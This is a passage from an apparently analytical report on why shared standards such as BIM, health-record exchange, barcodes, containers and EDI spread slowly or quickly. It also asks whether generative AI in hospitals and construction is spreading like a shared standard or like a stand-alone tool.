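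Even if the total is right, a shared data standard would not save $15.8 billion. The estimate doesn't subtract the cost of reaching the imagined industry, and much of it has little to do with file formats. In Chapman's breakdown, retyping during design and construction cost about $1.4 billion, or 9% of the total. The largest item, at $4.8 billion, was time that owners' staff spent checking information about buildings already in use. For example, a maintenance worker might have to walk to a door to see which hinge it has, because nobody trusts the records. A standard helps with that only if someone delivers accurate data at handover and someone else keeps it up to date for decades.

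### What the British mandate saved

Britain set a more ambitious target of a 20% saving for its whole construction strategy, which included changes to how government departments bought buildings as well as the BIM mandate. *BIM Adoption Issues in Infrastructure Construction Projects* (Pidgeon and Dawood, 2021) describes the 20% as the aim of the BIM mandate. Because the target covered the whole strategy, a lower national saving would not by itself show that BIM had failed, nor would a fall in building costs show that BIM was responsible.

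The government had no way to measure BIM's contribution when the mandate began. The Centre for Digital Built Britain (2020) says that after three years of compulsory BIM, senior people in industry and government were still asking for clarity about its benefits. It had commissioned the accounting firm PwC to develop a method, which PwC applied to the refurbishment of a government office in London and an upgrade to the Foss Barrier, a flood defence in York. According to CIBSE Journal's *BIM could save government £400m a year, PwC claims*, the estimated savings were 0.7% and 1.4% of capital spending up to handover, and 1.5% and 3% of all spending over the projects' whole lives.

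The £400 million figure comes from applying the capital savings to £31.7 billion of planned infrastructure spending. A 0.7% saving would be about £220 million and a 1.4% saving about £440 million, so the headline figure is near the top of a range based on two projects. Construction Management's *BIM benefits quantified for the first time* reports that the estimates are gross, meaning they do not subtract what the project teams spent on BIM. PwC also had no version of the Foss Barrier project without BIM for comparison, so it had to estimate what would have happened.

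Some claims are much larger. Pidgeon and Dawood's literature review includes a claim that BIM cuts costs by 33%, but also a 2012 finding that there was little or no data for comparing BIM projects with others. More recently, Burgess and colleagues used a model to estimate that BIM could cut the emissions from producing materials and constructing new buildings by 21 to 31% after ten years. Like the RAND forecast, this estimate describes what could happen under certain assumptions, and they also write that BIM's promise "is yet to be realised".

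### The productivity J-curve

A technology that saves little early on may still save money later, because firms first have to make complementary investments, such as training staff and redesigning their work. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how these investments can distort productivity statistics, since official figures mostly treat them as a cost and do not count what they create.

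Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells £10 million of work a year. It buys a new system, and for two years ten of its employees stop their normal work to write new procedures and train the others. From the third year, everyone is back at their normal work, and the firm sells £11 million a year.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per year | £10m | £9m | £11m |
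| New procedures and skills created per year | none | £1m | none |
| Measured output per employee | £100,000 | £90,000 | £110,000 |
| Output per employee, including new procedures and skills | £100,000 | £100,000 | £110,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first two years, although employees produce as much as before. Part of their output is new procedures and skills, which nobody buys and the statistics leave out. Productivity then appears to jump by 22% in the third year. On a graph, the dip and rise look like the letter J.

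The later figures are too high, for the opposite reason. The firm now has £2 million worth of procedures and skills, but the statistics do not count them as an input. If investments like these normally bring in 20% a year, they account for £400,000 of the extra £1 million. Only the other £600,000, or 6% of the original sales, is a real productivity gain. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if the statistics counted such investments related to computer hardware and software.

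Hospital cost studies do not have quite the same measurement problem, because a hospital's costs include what it pays staff during training. But if EHRs need complementary investment, the studies should show a similar pattern, with costs rising while the hospital reorganises and then falling below their old level.

### Late gains or small ones?

The J-curve can become an excuse, because a sponsor can answer any disappointing result by saying that the gains are still to come. It is useful as an explanation only if its predictions could turn out to be wrong. Gains should follow an initial dip, be larger where firms invested more in reorganising, and arrive within a stated time.

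Hospitals in IT-intensive areas fit these predictions well. Their costs rose and then fell after about three years, and they could most easily hire people to help with the reorganisation. Hospitals elsewhere did not fit them within the six years that Dranove and colleagues followed them. They may have been on a longer J-curve, or they may have paid for software without changing enough to benefit from it. The hospitals in Agha's study had also saved nothing after five years.

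Most hospitals that adopted EHRs under HITECH had a basic system by 2014, so on the three-year schedule they should have passed the dip and begun saving by about 2017. Bronsoler and colleagues still found only modest effects in 2021, though research usually appears several years after the events it studies. A modest lasting benefit, larger in well-run hospitals, fits this evidence better than a large but delayed one.

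Record exchange also seems to bring a small, lasting benefit. The 1.4% saving dates from when exchange was still rare. If the gains had grown steadily as networks matured, connected hospitals should have had a clear advantage by 2018, but they did not. The comparison is rough because one study measured total spending in an area and the other measured repeat scans and admissions.

For BIM, nobody has published a series of project costs long enough to show a J-curve or rule one out. PwC's estimates suggest a small benefit, most of it after handover. Those later savings would have to come from the operating phase, but the teams in the decoupling study skipped mainly the clauses about that phase. The J-curve predicts gains for firms that make the complementary investment, and many of these clients never made it. Waiting longer will not produce maintenance savings for an owner who did not ask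 for the door data at handover.

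## Which shared standards did spread, and what was different about them?

The product barcode, the shipping container and electronic ordering spread much faster than BIM and health records, although they too needed separate firms to adopt something compatible. All three are now ordinary. Researchers often study BIM and health records because both disappointed their sponsors, so those two cases could make any shared standard seem bound to fail.

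### The barcode

Around 1970, American grocers wanted checkouts that could read a product's details automatically. According to a history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, several equipment makers were already working on scanners with supermarket chains, but there was no standard product code for the machines to read.

Food manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers designed the Universal Product Code themselves, with no government oversight. Basker and Simcoe (2020), in *Upstream, Downstream*, describe the original code as two five-digit numbers. An industry council gave each manufacturer the first number, and the manufacturer chose the second for each product. The code contains no price or description, and the shop's computer looked up the price, so the firms had very little to agree on.

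The designers expected retailers to get most of the benefit and suppliers to bear significant costs. The same split discourages an architect from entering door data for the owner. Manufacturers took part anyway, partly because they feared that each large chain would otherwise impose its own symbol. Joining was also cheap, with a one-time fee that ranged from a couple of hundred dollars to a little over $10,000 depending on the manufacturer's revenue. Manufacturers also had to redesign their labels and sometimes buy better printing equipment. A scanning system for one large supermarket cost about $300,000 in 1982 dollars.

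So manufacturers adopted barcodes before most stores had scanners. By mid-1975, half the items in a supermarket, by volume, had barcodes, but only 30 stores were scanning them. The industry council thought the system needed barcodes on 75% of grocery labels and scanners in 8,000 supermarkets to reach critical mass. More than 90% of grocery products had barcodes by 1980, scanner purchases began to speed up around 1981, and by 1984 about 10,000 grocery stores had scanners. That was only 8% of all grocery stores, although the total includes small shops with little use for a scanner.

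Once nearly all packaged groceries had barcodes, a supermarket could benefit from scanners whether or not other shops bought them. Even before then, a store got part of the benefit when only some of its products had barcodes, because cashiers could type in the prices of the rest.

Basker and Simcoe also tested whether manufacturers responded to one another's adoption, using records on about 779,300 manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1992. For a firm that cans vegetables, for example, they measured how many makers of salad dressing, tobacco and magazines had registered for barcodes. These firms sell through the same shops, so their registrations give the shops a reason to buy scanners. A typical difference in this measure (one standard deviation) doubled a firm's chance of registering in a given year, from 0.34% to 0.67%. The effect shrank by about 30% when they allowed for lasting differences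 between industries and for industry growth. Registrations by other manufacturers in the same local area made no difference, so firms were probably not just copying their neighbours. The main weakness of the test is that they had almost no data on which shops had scanners, so they had to infer the scanners' influence.

Employment also rose at manufacturers that registered for barcodes, by about 10% in the year of registration and another 10% over the next two years, compared with similar firms that did not register. Basker and Simcoe think this is partly because growing firms were more likely to register, and partly because large retailers moved their orders to suppliers with barcodes. If retailers did move their orders, early adopters gained at their rivals' expense, which is a strong reason to adopt early even if the industry as a whole gains less.

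Outside groceries, big retailers did more to push barcode adoption. In 1983 Kmart began requiring its clothing suppliers to put a barcode on every item, and Walmart did the same in 1987.

### The shipping container

The container needed far more investment than the barcode and changed far more work. Before it, dockers loaded barrels, sacks and crates by hand, and a ship often spent two-thirds of its time in port. In 1956 Malcom McLean, an American trucking entrepreneur who had moved into shipping, sent 58 containers by sea from Newark to Houston. The service needed only one company's ship and two ports, so McLean could start without other shipping lines, and his company was soon taking orders for the return journey.

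For the next ten years, shipping lines used boxes of different sizes to suit their own cargo and routes. In 1961 a US government agency set standard sizes and announced that only ships designed for them could receive construction subsidies. The international standard followed in stages. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, date the agreement on sizes to 1964 and on strength and lifting to 1965, while other accounts date the standard to 1967 or 1968. According to the consultancy Frontier Economics, the breakthrough in negotiations over the fixings that let a crane lift any container came when McLean released his patent on them free of charge.

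Shipping lines paid most of the early costs of container shipping. Established ports such as New York and London were reluctant to spend much on an unproven technology, so many lines used small ports and installed their own cranes. Once containers succeeded, ports competed to attract the lines, and governments paid for many of the new terminals.

Dock work changed within a few years. Between 1965 and 1970/71, according to figures that Bernhofen and colleagues compiled for Britain and Europe, the cargo that a docker handled rose from 1.7 to 30 tons an hour. The journey from Europe to Australia fell from 70 days to 34. Dockers' unions resisted, but in many places they could not save the jobs because the trade moved to other ports. Tilbury and Felixstowe took over from London and Liverpool, and Newark took business from New York. An industry can change its methods quickly if customers can leave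 the people who use the old ones, but leaving is much harder for patients in a town with only one hospital.

As with health records, how long the container took to spread depends on what one counts. *Diffusion of Containerization* (Rua, 2014) covers 145 countries and 684 ports. Half the countries had at least one container port within 20 years of the first voyage, and almost 90% did by 1983. The share of trade that travelled in containers rose much more slowly, and took off only after about half the countries had built a container port. Rua attributes the delay to exporters' fixed costs, which fell as companies began to lease containers and to combine small loads from several customers in one box.

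Bernhofen and colleagues found faster growth in Britain, where containers' share of suitable cargo rose from 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973. In Japan it rose from 20% in 1970 to over 80% in the late 1970s. Both countries were large, rich traders, and the researchers counted only goods that fit in a container, whereas Rua counted nearly all general cargo and included many poorer countries.

Most later adopters built their first port when partners accounting for more than 60% of their trade already had one. This is consistent with critical mass but is weak evidence for it, because any country that adopts late will have mostly partners that have already adopted.

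### Electronic ordering

Electronic data interchange (EDI) lets a buyer's computer send an order directly to a supplier's computer. In the United States the main standard is X12, which a committee began to develop in 1979. By December 1992 the committee had approved 161 types of message for publication, according to *Themes of Power and Trust in EDI Relationships* (Hart and Saunders, 1993). But a supplier needed only the few that its customers used, such as the purchase order.

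Large buyers drove its adoption. By 1989 Chrysler required X12 messages between its assembly plants and outside suppliers, according to the lecture slides *Implementing EDI under Suspicions of Coercion*. *Business Value of Information Technology* (Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur, 1995) used about ten years of data from Chrysler's assembly centres and estimated that the better information EDI provided saved about $60 per vehicle. Including savings on preparing and sending documents, the total was over $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year.

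Those were Chrysler's savings. A supplier might save little, but if it earns $200,000 a year from one customer, it will spend $20,000 on a system to keep that customer. A dominant buyer can therefore overcome split incentives without paying anyone. It has less power over firms that can't afford or operate the system. *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations* attributes part of the shortfall in EDI use to resistance from small companies, which had little money or computing skill.

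The buyer also cannot easily force a supplier to reorganise. Suppliers could meet a customer's demand for EDI by printing each electronic order and typing it into their own system, a practice common enough that the trade called it "rip and read". Hart and Saunders (1997), in *Power and Trust*, argue that where firms treat EDI as a chance to build trust, the relationship can support deeper changes, such as redesigned operations.

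Retailers such as Walmart began to use daily sales data to order clothing often and in small quantities, and expected suppliers to deliver quickly. Abernathy, Dunlop and colleagues (1995), in *The Information-Integrated Channel*, surveyed 118 business units that made about 30% of American clothing by value, and asked about their practices in 1988 and 1992. The units under most pressure from these retailers were the most likely to invest in information links and distribution. The pressure had a weaker effect on how they made clothes.

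Under the traditional system, a shirt that needed less than 20 minutes of labour could take six weeks to get from cutting to packaging, because bundles of parts waited at each stage. Electronic orders did not shorten that wait. A manufacturer that adopted the new links without changing its factory had to keep more finished shirts in stock, which moved the retailer's costs to the supplier. Abernathy and colleagues found that firms that had also made major changes to production did much better than firms with little beyond the basic links. Well-run firms may have been more likely to change their factories, so the changes may not explain the whole difference.

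### Two national health programmes

Denmark connected its doctors much sooner than the United States did. In 1994 its public authorities set up MedCom to replace common paper forms with standard electronic messages, including prescriptions, laboratory results, referrals and discharge letters. MedCom tested whether each vendor's software handled the messages correctly. Within about ten years nearly all Danish family doctors were using the messages. A discharge letter went straight into the doctor's system, and the hospital and the doctor could each keep their own software.

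Denmark had several advantages. It has only five or six million people, public authorities pay for most health care, and every resident has had a personal identification number since 1968, so software can usually match a record to the right person. Being a small country with a single health system made it easier to decide on a standard, but that may not fully explain why the standard spread.

England's experience counts against that explanation. England also has a national health service and a national patient number, and its government spent far more. In 2002 it launched the National Programme for IT, which aimed to give every patient an electronic care record by 2010. It divided the country into five regions and gave large suppliers contracts to install centrally chosen systems in each. One supplier, Accenture, withdrew from most of its work in 2006, and the health service ended its contract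 with another, Fujitsu, in 2008. In 2011 the National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on care records systems was not value for money. The government announced that year that it would dismantle the programme.

Some parts of the same programme worked. It built a national broadband network for the health service, and by the end of 2007 every acute hospital trust in England could store and view X-rays digitally. A hospital benefits from digital X-rays even if no other hospital has them, and radiologists can read them much as before. The care records systems, by contrast, changed how nearly every doctor and nurse worked, and hospitals had little say in choosing them. Both had the same central money and authority, so this is a better comparison than the one between England and Denmark.

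### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with BIM and the exchange of American health records. The years are counted from the date of the standard or the launch of the programme until most of the intended users were using it.

| Case | Standard or launch | Years to broad use | Who paid | Who could compel adoption | How much work changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode in US groceries | 1973 | About 7 for labels, more than 11 for scanning | Manufacturers for labels, shops for scanners | Nobody at first | Little for manufacturers, more in shops |
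| Shipping container | 1964–68 | About 7 in Britain, about 16 to reach 90% of countries | Shipping lines, then ports and governments | Nobody, but US ship subsidies required standard sizes | Almost everything at the docks |
| Electronic ordering in the US | 1979 | About 10 at Chrysler, longer for small firms | Each firm for its own system | Large buyers | Little to receive orders, a lot to fill them faster |
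| Danish health messages | 1994 | About 10 | Mostly public bodies | Public bodies that paid the doctors | Little |
| England's care records | 2002 | Abandoned after 9 | Central government | Central government, in principle | A lot |
| BIM in the UK | 2011 | About 7 for software; 35% followed the standards after 8 | Mostly the firms | Central departments, on their own projects | A lot |
| Exchange of US health records | 2009 | 16 for three-quarters of hospitals | Government subsidies, hospitals and doctors | Federal government, with little enforcement until 2025 | A lot for doctors |

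Narrow scope is the feature most consistently associated with fast adoption. The barcode is a number, the container standard covers a box's size, strength and fixings but not its contents, and MedCom dealt with one form at a time. But narrow scope is not enough, since COBie covers much less than IFC and fewer British respondents used it, because few clients asked for it.

Where standards spread quickly, early adopters also benefited before others joined. McLean cut loading costs on one route, and a supermarket that bought scanners in 1981 already had barcoded products on its shelves. By contrast, the first hospitals to send electronic summaries often found that the recipient could not load them.

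A dominant buyer helped standards spread in car manufacturing and clothing, but grocery labels and containers spread without one. The British government was also a dominant buyer, and it got the software without most of the procedures. Unlike many British clients, Chrysler used the data every day. If a supplier's shipping message was wrong, the assembly plant would find out when the parts arrived and tell the supplier. Errors in a building model's door data may go unnoticed for six years.

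This is probably also why formal penalties matter less in these cases than one might expect. Neither the barcode nor the container needed fines, because people noticed mistakes at once. A crane cannot easily lift a box with the wrong fixings, and a scanner will not read a smudged label. In American health care, by contrast, a hospital could fail to share records for years without consequence. Penalties are most useful where the other party cannot see a failure or cannot do anything about it.

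Workable converters existed both for standards that spread quickly and for those that spread slowly. A cashier who types in a price is a kind of converter, and so is a depot that packs several small loads into one container. These converters let firms adopt a standard before everyone else was ready. The fax machine does the same for hospitals, but it has also let many nursing homes and clinics put off joining.

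The shipping container is the exception to the pattern that standards spread fastest where they change work least. Its backers could build new ports instead of persuading the old ones to reorganise. Builders and hospitals have less opportunity to start afresh, though a new firm that designs, builds and maintains its own buildings could try.

### The AI interoperability cases

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) also draws on older standards, to advise governments and companies on making AI rules and systems compatible. Its four cases are the telegraph, the internet, a European project to measure nanomaterials, and INSPIRE, a 2007 EU law that requires member states to publish environmental maps and data in shared formats.

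The telegraph and the internet fit the pattern above. Before 1865, clerks at national borders had to copy out and resend telegrams because neighbouring countries used different equipment and codes. In 1865, twenty countries agreed on common methods and on fees. The agreement was narrow, and a country benefited as soon as it connected to one neighbour. Within ten years, direct lines linked Europe's main economic centres.

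The internet case is more informative because it includes a rival standard that failed. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the design of the internet's protocols in 1974. The US Defense Department began using them in 1980 and put them into its own network in 1983. From 1978 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) worked on an alternative called OSI, which several European governments favoured and tried to mandate, but it never gained a foothold in the market. Faveri and colleagues cite the historian Andrew Russell, who argues that ISO's open, formal process gave opponents room to delay and disrupt the work. They also attribute the outcome to the US government's purchasing. As with Chrysler, the buyer that pushed the winning standard ran its own network on it.

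INSPIRE looks more like the British BIM mandate. Only one member state wrote it into national law by the 2009 deadline, and the European Commission began legal proceedings against 26 others. By 2023 more than 95% of the required datasets were available online. Yet the Commission's 2022 evaluation found that 35% of the datasets on rivers and other waters were out of date, and Greece and Italy kept separate systems for domestic use. Enforcement got the data published but did not ensure that it was maintained. Denmark did better here too, tying INSPIRE to its own digital government plans and cutting the cost of its environmental reporting by 40%.

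We can learn less about diffusion from the nanomaterials project. It tested more than 40 measurement techniques and produced 23 standard procedures and a software tool, which hundreds of organisations have used. But a laboratory can benefit from a tested procedure even if no other laboratory uses it, so the procedures are closer to stand-alone tools.

Faveri and colleagues conclude that industries should set standards early, since incompatible systems become much harder to reconcile once people depend on them. The telegraph is their example of early success, although France and Germany already had incompatible systems in 1865. The shipping container is a counterexample, because its standard came after about ten years of private box sizes, when shipping lines already knew what worked. IFC shows that an early start does not guarantee quick results. Waiting does cause problems, but nobody in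 these cases compared them with the problems of standardising too soon.

### How far a few cases can go

Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of cases is biased towards Europe and North America. The cases in the table also favour standards that succeeded. The barcode and the container are famous because they succeeded, while most failed standards leave little evidence behind. OSI would have left little too if it had not had a famous rival. A list of what the successes have in common will therefore include features that many forgotten failures also had.

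There are also about as many features as cases. The barcode was narrow, cheap for manufacturers and useful to a single shop, so its history cannot show which of these mattered most. Historians might also classify the cases differently. For example, the container looks narrow if they count only the box, but very broad if they include the cranes, ships, railways and depots that had to change with it.

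Still, a few cases can refute a general claim. The shipping container shows that fragmented industries can make large changes quickly, and England's care records show that a central payer is not enough. Comparisons within one case are stronger evidence because more of the background stays the same. Two examples are the comparison of X-rays with care records in England, and the comparison of manufacturers in Basker and Simcoe's data that sold through different kinds of shop. A better test would list every standard that a standards body published in a given decade, including those nobody used, and follow each for 20 years.

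The cases support forecasting a range of lags rather than a single typical figure. Where firms needed to change little, or could bypass those who refused to change, broad use came about 7 to 10 years after the standard appeared. Where many existing organisations had to change how they worked, broad use took 15 years or more, and adoption was often still incomplete then.

The lags are longer when measured from the first use of a technology instead of from the standard. Rua compares the container's 20 years to reach half of countries with earlier estimates for other kinds of transport: 35 years for trucks, 42 for air freight, 44 for cars and 79 for freight railways. Those technologies needed roads, airports and track as well as agreement, so they are a poor guide to software. But the comparison shows that the container spread unusually fast for something that needed so much new equipment.

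## Is AI spreading like a shared standard or like a stand-alone tool?

So far, AI has spread mostly as a stand-alone tool. Generative AI (software that produces new text, images or other content) became widely available in late 2022, and within three years about three-quarters of US hospitals were using it. It is also catching on in construction. Health care was slow to adopt shared records, and construction was slow to adopt building models, so fragmentation does not slow every new technology. But most of the figures on AI count an organisation as a user if it uses AI at all, and the few studies of how much people use it have found less impressive results.

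### Hospitals

The share of US hospitals that reported using generative AI integrated with their electronic health record (EHR) roughly doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The 2025 share was 77% when generative AI outside the EHR was also counted. These figures come from the American Hospital Association's IT survey, which also tracks EHRs and record exchange. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covers 2,174 hospitals in the 2024 survey, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) covers 2,203 in the 2025 survey.

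At each hospital, the person who knows most about its IT ticks "yes" or "no" for each type of AI. A hospital can tick "yes" whether 20 doctors are trying out a note-taking program or every doctor uses it.

Installation records, which don't rely on hospitals' own answers, also show widespread use. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, used Epic's records of which customers had installed, or were installing, an ambient AI tool from its marketplace. These tools, also called AI scribes, listen to a patient's visit and draft the doctor's note. In June 2025, 63% of the 2,784 hospitals on Epic belonged to a health system that had or was installing one. In the hospital survey, 73% of all hospitals used AI for this purpose. The survey ran until October and included tools from outside Epic's marketplace, which may explain some of the difference.

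Richwine and her co-authors say that generative AI spread even faster than EHRs did when the government was paying hospitals to adopt them. Between 2010 and 2014, the share of hospitals with a basic EHR never rose by more than 17 percentage points in a year, according to ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016). The share with generative AI in their EHR rose by about 30 points in one year, without a comparable subsidy.

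But a hospital counted as having a basic EHR only if ten separate functions each worked in at least one unit, while a single AI tool is enough to count as using AI. By a looser measure, 72% of hospitals already possessed a certified EHR in 2011. Generative AI has clearly spread fast, but some of its lead over EHRs comes from the easier test.

Hospitals also followed through on their plans to adopt AI. In 2024, 32% had generative AI and another 25% planned to adopt it within a year. That would have brought the total to 56%, and the actual figure was 61%. In construction, by contrast, similar plans to adopt BIM have not raised the number of users. A hospital can buy a note-taking program without waiting for its partners to buy one.

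Some of the remaining delay comes from hospitals' own caution. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year. Those that tested most of their older, predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after installation were 12 percentage points less likely to have started using generative AI than those that took only one of these three steps.

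### Which tasks hospitals use AI for

If the need to coordinate slows the spread of AI, we would expect hospitals to use it less for tasks that involve other organisations. The 2025 survey covered eight uses of generative AI.

| Task | Share of hospitals | Who is involved outside the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes from a recorded visit | 73% | Nobody |
| Suggesting billing codes from the chart | 45% | Nobody at this step |
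| Writing messages to patients | 42% | The patient |
| Writing discharge summaries for patients | 34% | The patient |
| Summarising a chart when one nurse takes over from another | 33% | Nobody |
| Answering patients through a chatbot | 32% | The patient |
| Writing requests for prior authorisation | 30% | The insurer |
| Summarising a chart when a patient arrives from another care setting | 26% | The previous provider |

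The two tasks at the bottom are the ones that involve another organisation. If the order were random, they would take the last two places about one time in 28. However, prior authorisation, the approval an insurer may require before agreeing to pay for a treatment, is only two points behind chatbots, so a small change would break the pattern.

The fairest comparison is between the two kinds of chart summary, since both condense a long chart for somebody taking over a patient's care. Use is at 33% for handoffs between nurses, where the chart is already in the hospital's own system, and 26% for patients arriving from a nursing home, whose charts have to come from outside, sometimes still by mail or fax.

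The gap between drafting notes and summarising charts for nurses is 40 points, although neither task involves anyone outside the hospital. So most of the gap between the most and least common tasks has nothing to do with working across organisations.

Some of these products are probably newer than others, but the survey does not record when hospitals could first buy a tool for each task. Scribes have had time to spread, since some large academic centres began introducing them in June 2023.

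The tasks also differ in how easily someone can catch a mistake. A doctor who was in the room can read the draft note and see that the dose of blood thinner is wrong. A nurse starting her shift wasn't there, so she can check a summary only by reading the chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her. Richwine and her co-authors likewise suggest that hospitals see scribes as relatively low-risk.

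The evidence on predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of developing an infection, is similarly mixed. Of its seven uses in the survey, the most common was predicting the risks of patients already in the hospital (70%), and the least common was monitoring people's health, for example through wearable devices (39%). Monitoring depends on outside data, but recommending treatments, which a hospital can do with its own data, was only slightly more common (41%).

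None of these tasks is fully coordination-heavy. A program that drafts a request for prior authorisation saves the hospital time even if the insurer reads the request as before. In a coordination-heavy version, the hospital's system would submit the request to the insurer's system and get a decision back, so the insurer would have to accept such requests and trust the data in them. The survey doesn't cover such uses, so it can't show how quickly they are spreading. It shows only that hospitals are a little slower to use AI for paperwork that involves other organisations.

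### Do generative tools need less from the EHR?

Predictive AI usually needs structured data, meaning facts stored in fixed fields, such as a temperature or a test result. Generative AI can work from ordinary text or a recording. Richwine and colleagues suggest that this helped it spread, because a hospital can use an AI scribe without first having well-organised, interoperable records.

Hospitals' choice of suppliers fits this idea. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had a tool from an outside developer and 61% had one from their EHR developer. Among those using predictive AI, 68% had a tool from an outside developer and 74% had one from their EHR developer. An outside firm can sell a chatbot for patients without much access to the record, and 83% of hospitals with such chatbots got them only from sources other than their EHR developer. Staff write messages to patients inside the EHR,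 and 77% of hospitals that used AI for these messages got it only from their EHR developer.

Critical access hospitals, a Medicare category for small rural hospitals, were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. For generative AI the gap was 3 points and not statistically significant. But the uncertainty is wide enough to include an 8-point gap, so this is only weak evidence that the gap is smaller for generative AI.

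The effect of the EHR vendor, however, suggests that generative tools depend on the EHR about as much as predictive tools do. After adjusting for size, operating margin and membership of a larger system, hospitals on Epic were 20 percentage points more likely than others to use generative AI and 21 points more likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 49% of Epic hospitals used generative AI within their EHR, compared with 16% of Oracle's customers and 14% of Meditech's.

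Both findings can be true. An AI scribe may not need tidy data to write a note, but the hospital still needs somewhere to put the note, and doctors are more likely to use a tool that appears on the screen they already have open. Among hospitals that used AI, those using AI from their EHR developer had on average 2.5 more uses for it, out of 16, than those that did not. The survey can't rule out that hospitals that chose Epic were already keener on technology.

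A hospital on Epic depends on its vendor for new AI features, but it can switch one on without coordinating with partners, so the feature still spreads like a stand-alone tool. It can spread quickly because the hospital has already done the slow and expensive work of installing an EHR. The hospital does risk lock-in, because a vendor that controls access to the record can favour its own AI products over those of outside firms.

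### Construction

In construction, too, AI has recently spread faster than the shared standard, BIM. In NBS's 2025 survey of about 550 professionals, more than two in five had made AI part of their daily work (*AI adoption surges as digital anxiety grips the construction sector*, 2025). Five years earlier, fewer than one in ten used it. Over the same period, the share using BIM stayed at about 70%.

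AI compares less favourably with BIM when both are measured at the same stage. BIM use in the NBS surveys rose from 13% to 54% in the five years after 2011, which is at least as fast as AI's rise. AI's growth may still be more remarkable because, unlike BIM, it has no government mandate behind it. But BIM's early growth gave no sign that it would later level off.

Architects, engineers and specifiers mostly use AI to search for technical information, draft and review text, and analyse project data. An architect can ask a chatbot which fire rating a door needs without involving the contractor or the supplier. Trying AI is also cheap, because many firms get AI features in software they already pay for. A small subcontractor that can't justify the cost of BIM can still use a chatbot to write its quotes.

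Smaller firms do seem to be adopting AI. In a survey of building firms by two trade bodies, covering the first half of 2026, 57% were using AI more than they had a year earlier and 22% did not use it at all (Designing Buildings, *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction*, 2026). The 57% includes any increase, even from using a chatbot once last year to twice this year.

A larger survey measured both trials and regular use of AI. For RICS, the professional body for surveyors, Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) analysed 1,883 responses from construction and 1,265 from commercial property around the world. In construction, 39% of respondents said their organisation was running early pilots, and 19% said it used AI regularly in specific processes, up from 12% in 2025. About 4% said it used AI widely or throughout the organisation. Almost two-thirds said their organisation was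 unprepared or minimally prepared to implement AI.

In commercial property the share running pilots was also 39%, but 29% used AI regularly and 6% used it widely. Of the organisations that had started using AI, about 47% in commercial property had moved beyond pilots, compared with 37% in construction.

Storey, Sawhney and Pitman think the way property and construction firms hold data helps explain this. A property firm keeps data on the same buildings for years, so a tool that works in March will probably still work in April. On a construction project, many firms produce data to different standards, and the next project starts again with new data. A contractor that has taught an AI tool to read one architect's door schedules may have to do it again for the next architect. If this is right, fragmentation does little to stop construction firms from trying AI but makes it harder for them to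 use it routinely.

There are other explanations. Developers added AI to property software earlier than to construction software, and property firms have a steadier income to pay for it. Property respondents were also more likely than construction respondents to name data quality as a barrier, the opposite of what we would expect if construction's data were the main problem. Construction respondents most often named a lack of skilled staff. Storey and colleagues argue that firms notice bad data only once they use AI seriously. That is plausible, but if it is true, we cannot use complaints about data to judge which industry has the worse data.

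### How much people use it

The best evidence on depth comes from AI scribes. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. They used EHR logs to compare changes in working time between clinicians who got access to a scribe and colleagues who did not.

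All five centres would count as users of generative AI in the hospital survey, but only 1,809 of the clinicians in the study (21%) had access to a scribe, and 577 (7%) are known to have used one in at least half of their visits. Mass General Brigham accounts for much of the low access rate, because it supplied 5,392 of the clinicians and gave access to 7% of them. At the other four centres, 45% of clinicians had access.

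Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that 32% of the scribe's users used it in more than half of their visits. That figure counts 452 clinicians with no usage data as light users. Among those with usage data, the share was 43%, so by either measure most clinicians who got a scribe did not use it in most of their visits.

For every eight hours of scheduled patients, clinicians with access to a scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 17.7), a cut of about 3%, and 16 fewer minutes on notes, a cut of about 10%. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, which brought in an estimated $167 a month per clinician. Their time in the record outside working hours fell by about three minutes, which was not statistically significant.

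Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits spent 27 fewer minutes on notes and 21 fewer in the health record. The gains may grow with use, or the clinicians with the most to gain may have used the scribe most. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so the average may also overstate what reluctant colleagues would save. All the centres were academic and used Epic, so results may differ at smaller hospitals with other software.

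Other studies also found modest savings. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, the median time in the record per appointment fell by 2.0 minutes among clinicians with a scribe and by 0.4 minutes among those without. Rotenstein and colleagues cite a randomised trial of two products, in which one cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% and the other made no clear difference. Savings depend partly on the product, so a hospital's use of AI scribes is a poor guide to how much time it saves.

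Writing notes is also only part of the work. Before they got a scribe, the clinicians at the five centres spent about 7.4 hours in the record for every eight hours of scheduled patients, including 2.7 hours on notes. Even a scribe that eliminated all the time spent on notes would leave more than 60% of those hours. The remaining work includes reading charts, ordering tests and answering messages, and some of it depends on what other organisations send.

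Coordination problems can't explain these small savings, because a hospital can use an AI scribe without any cooperation from other hospitals. A stand-alone tool can spread quickly and still change little, because organisations may buy it before most of their staff rely on it.

### The whole economy

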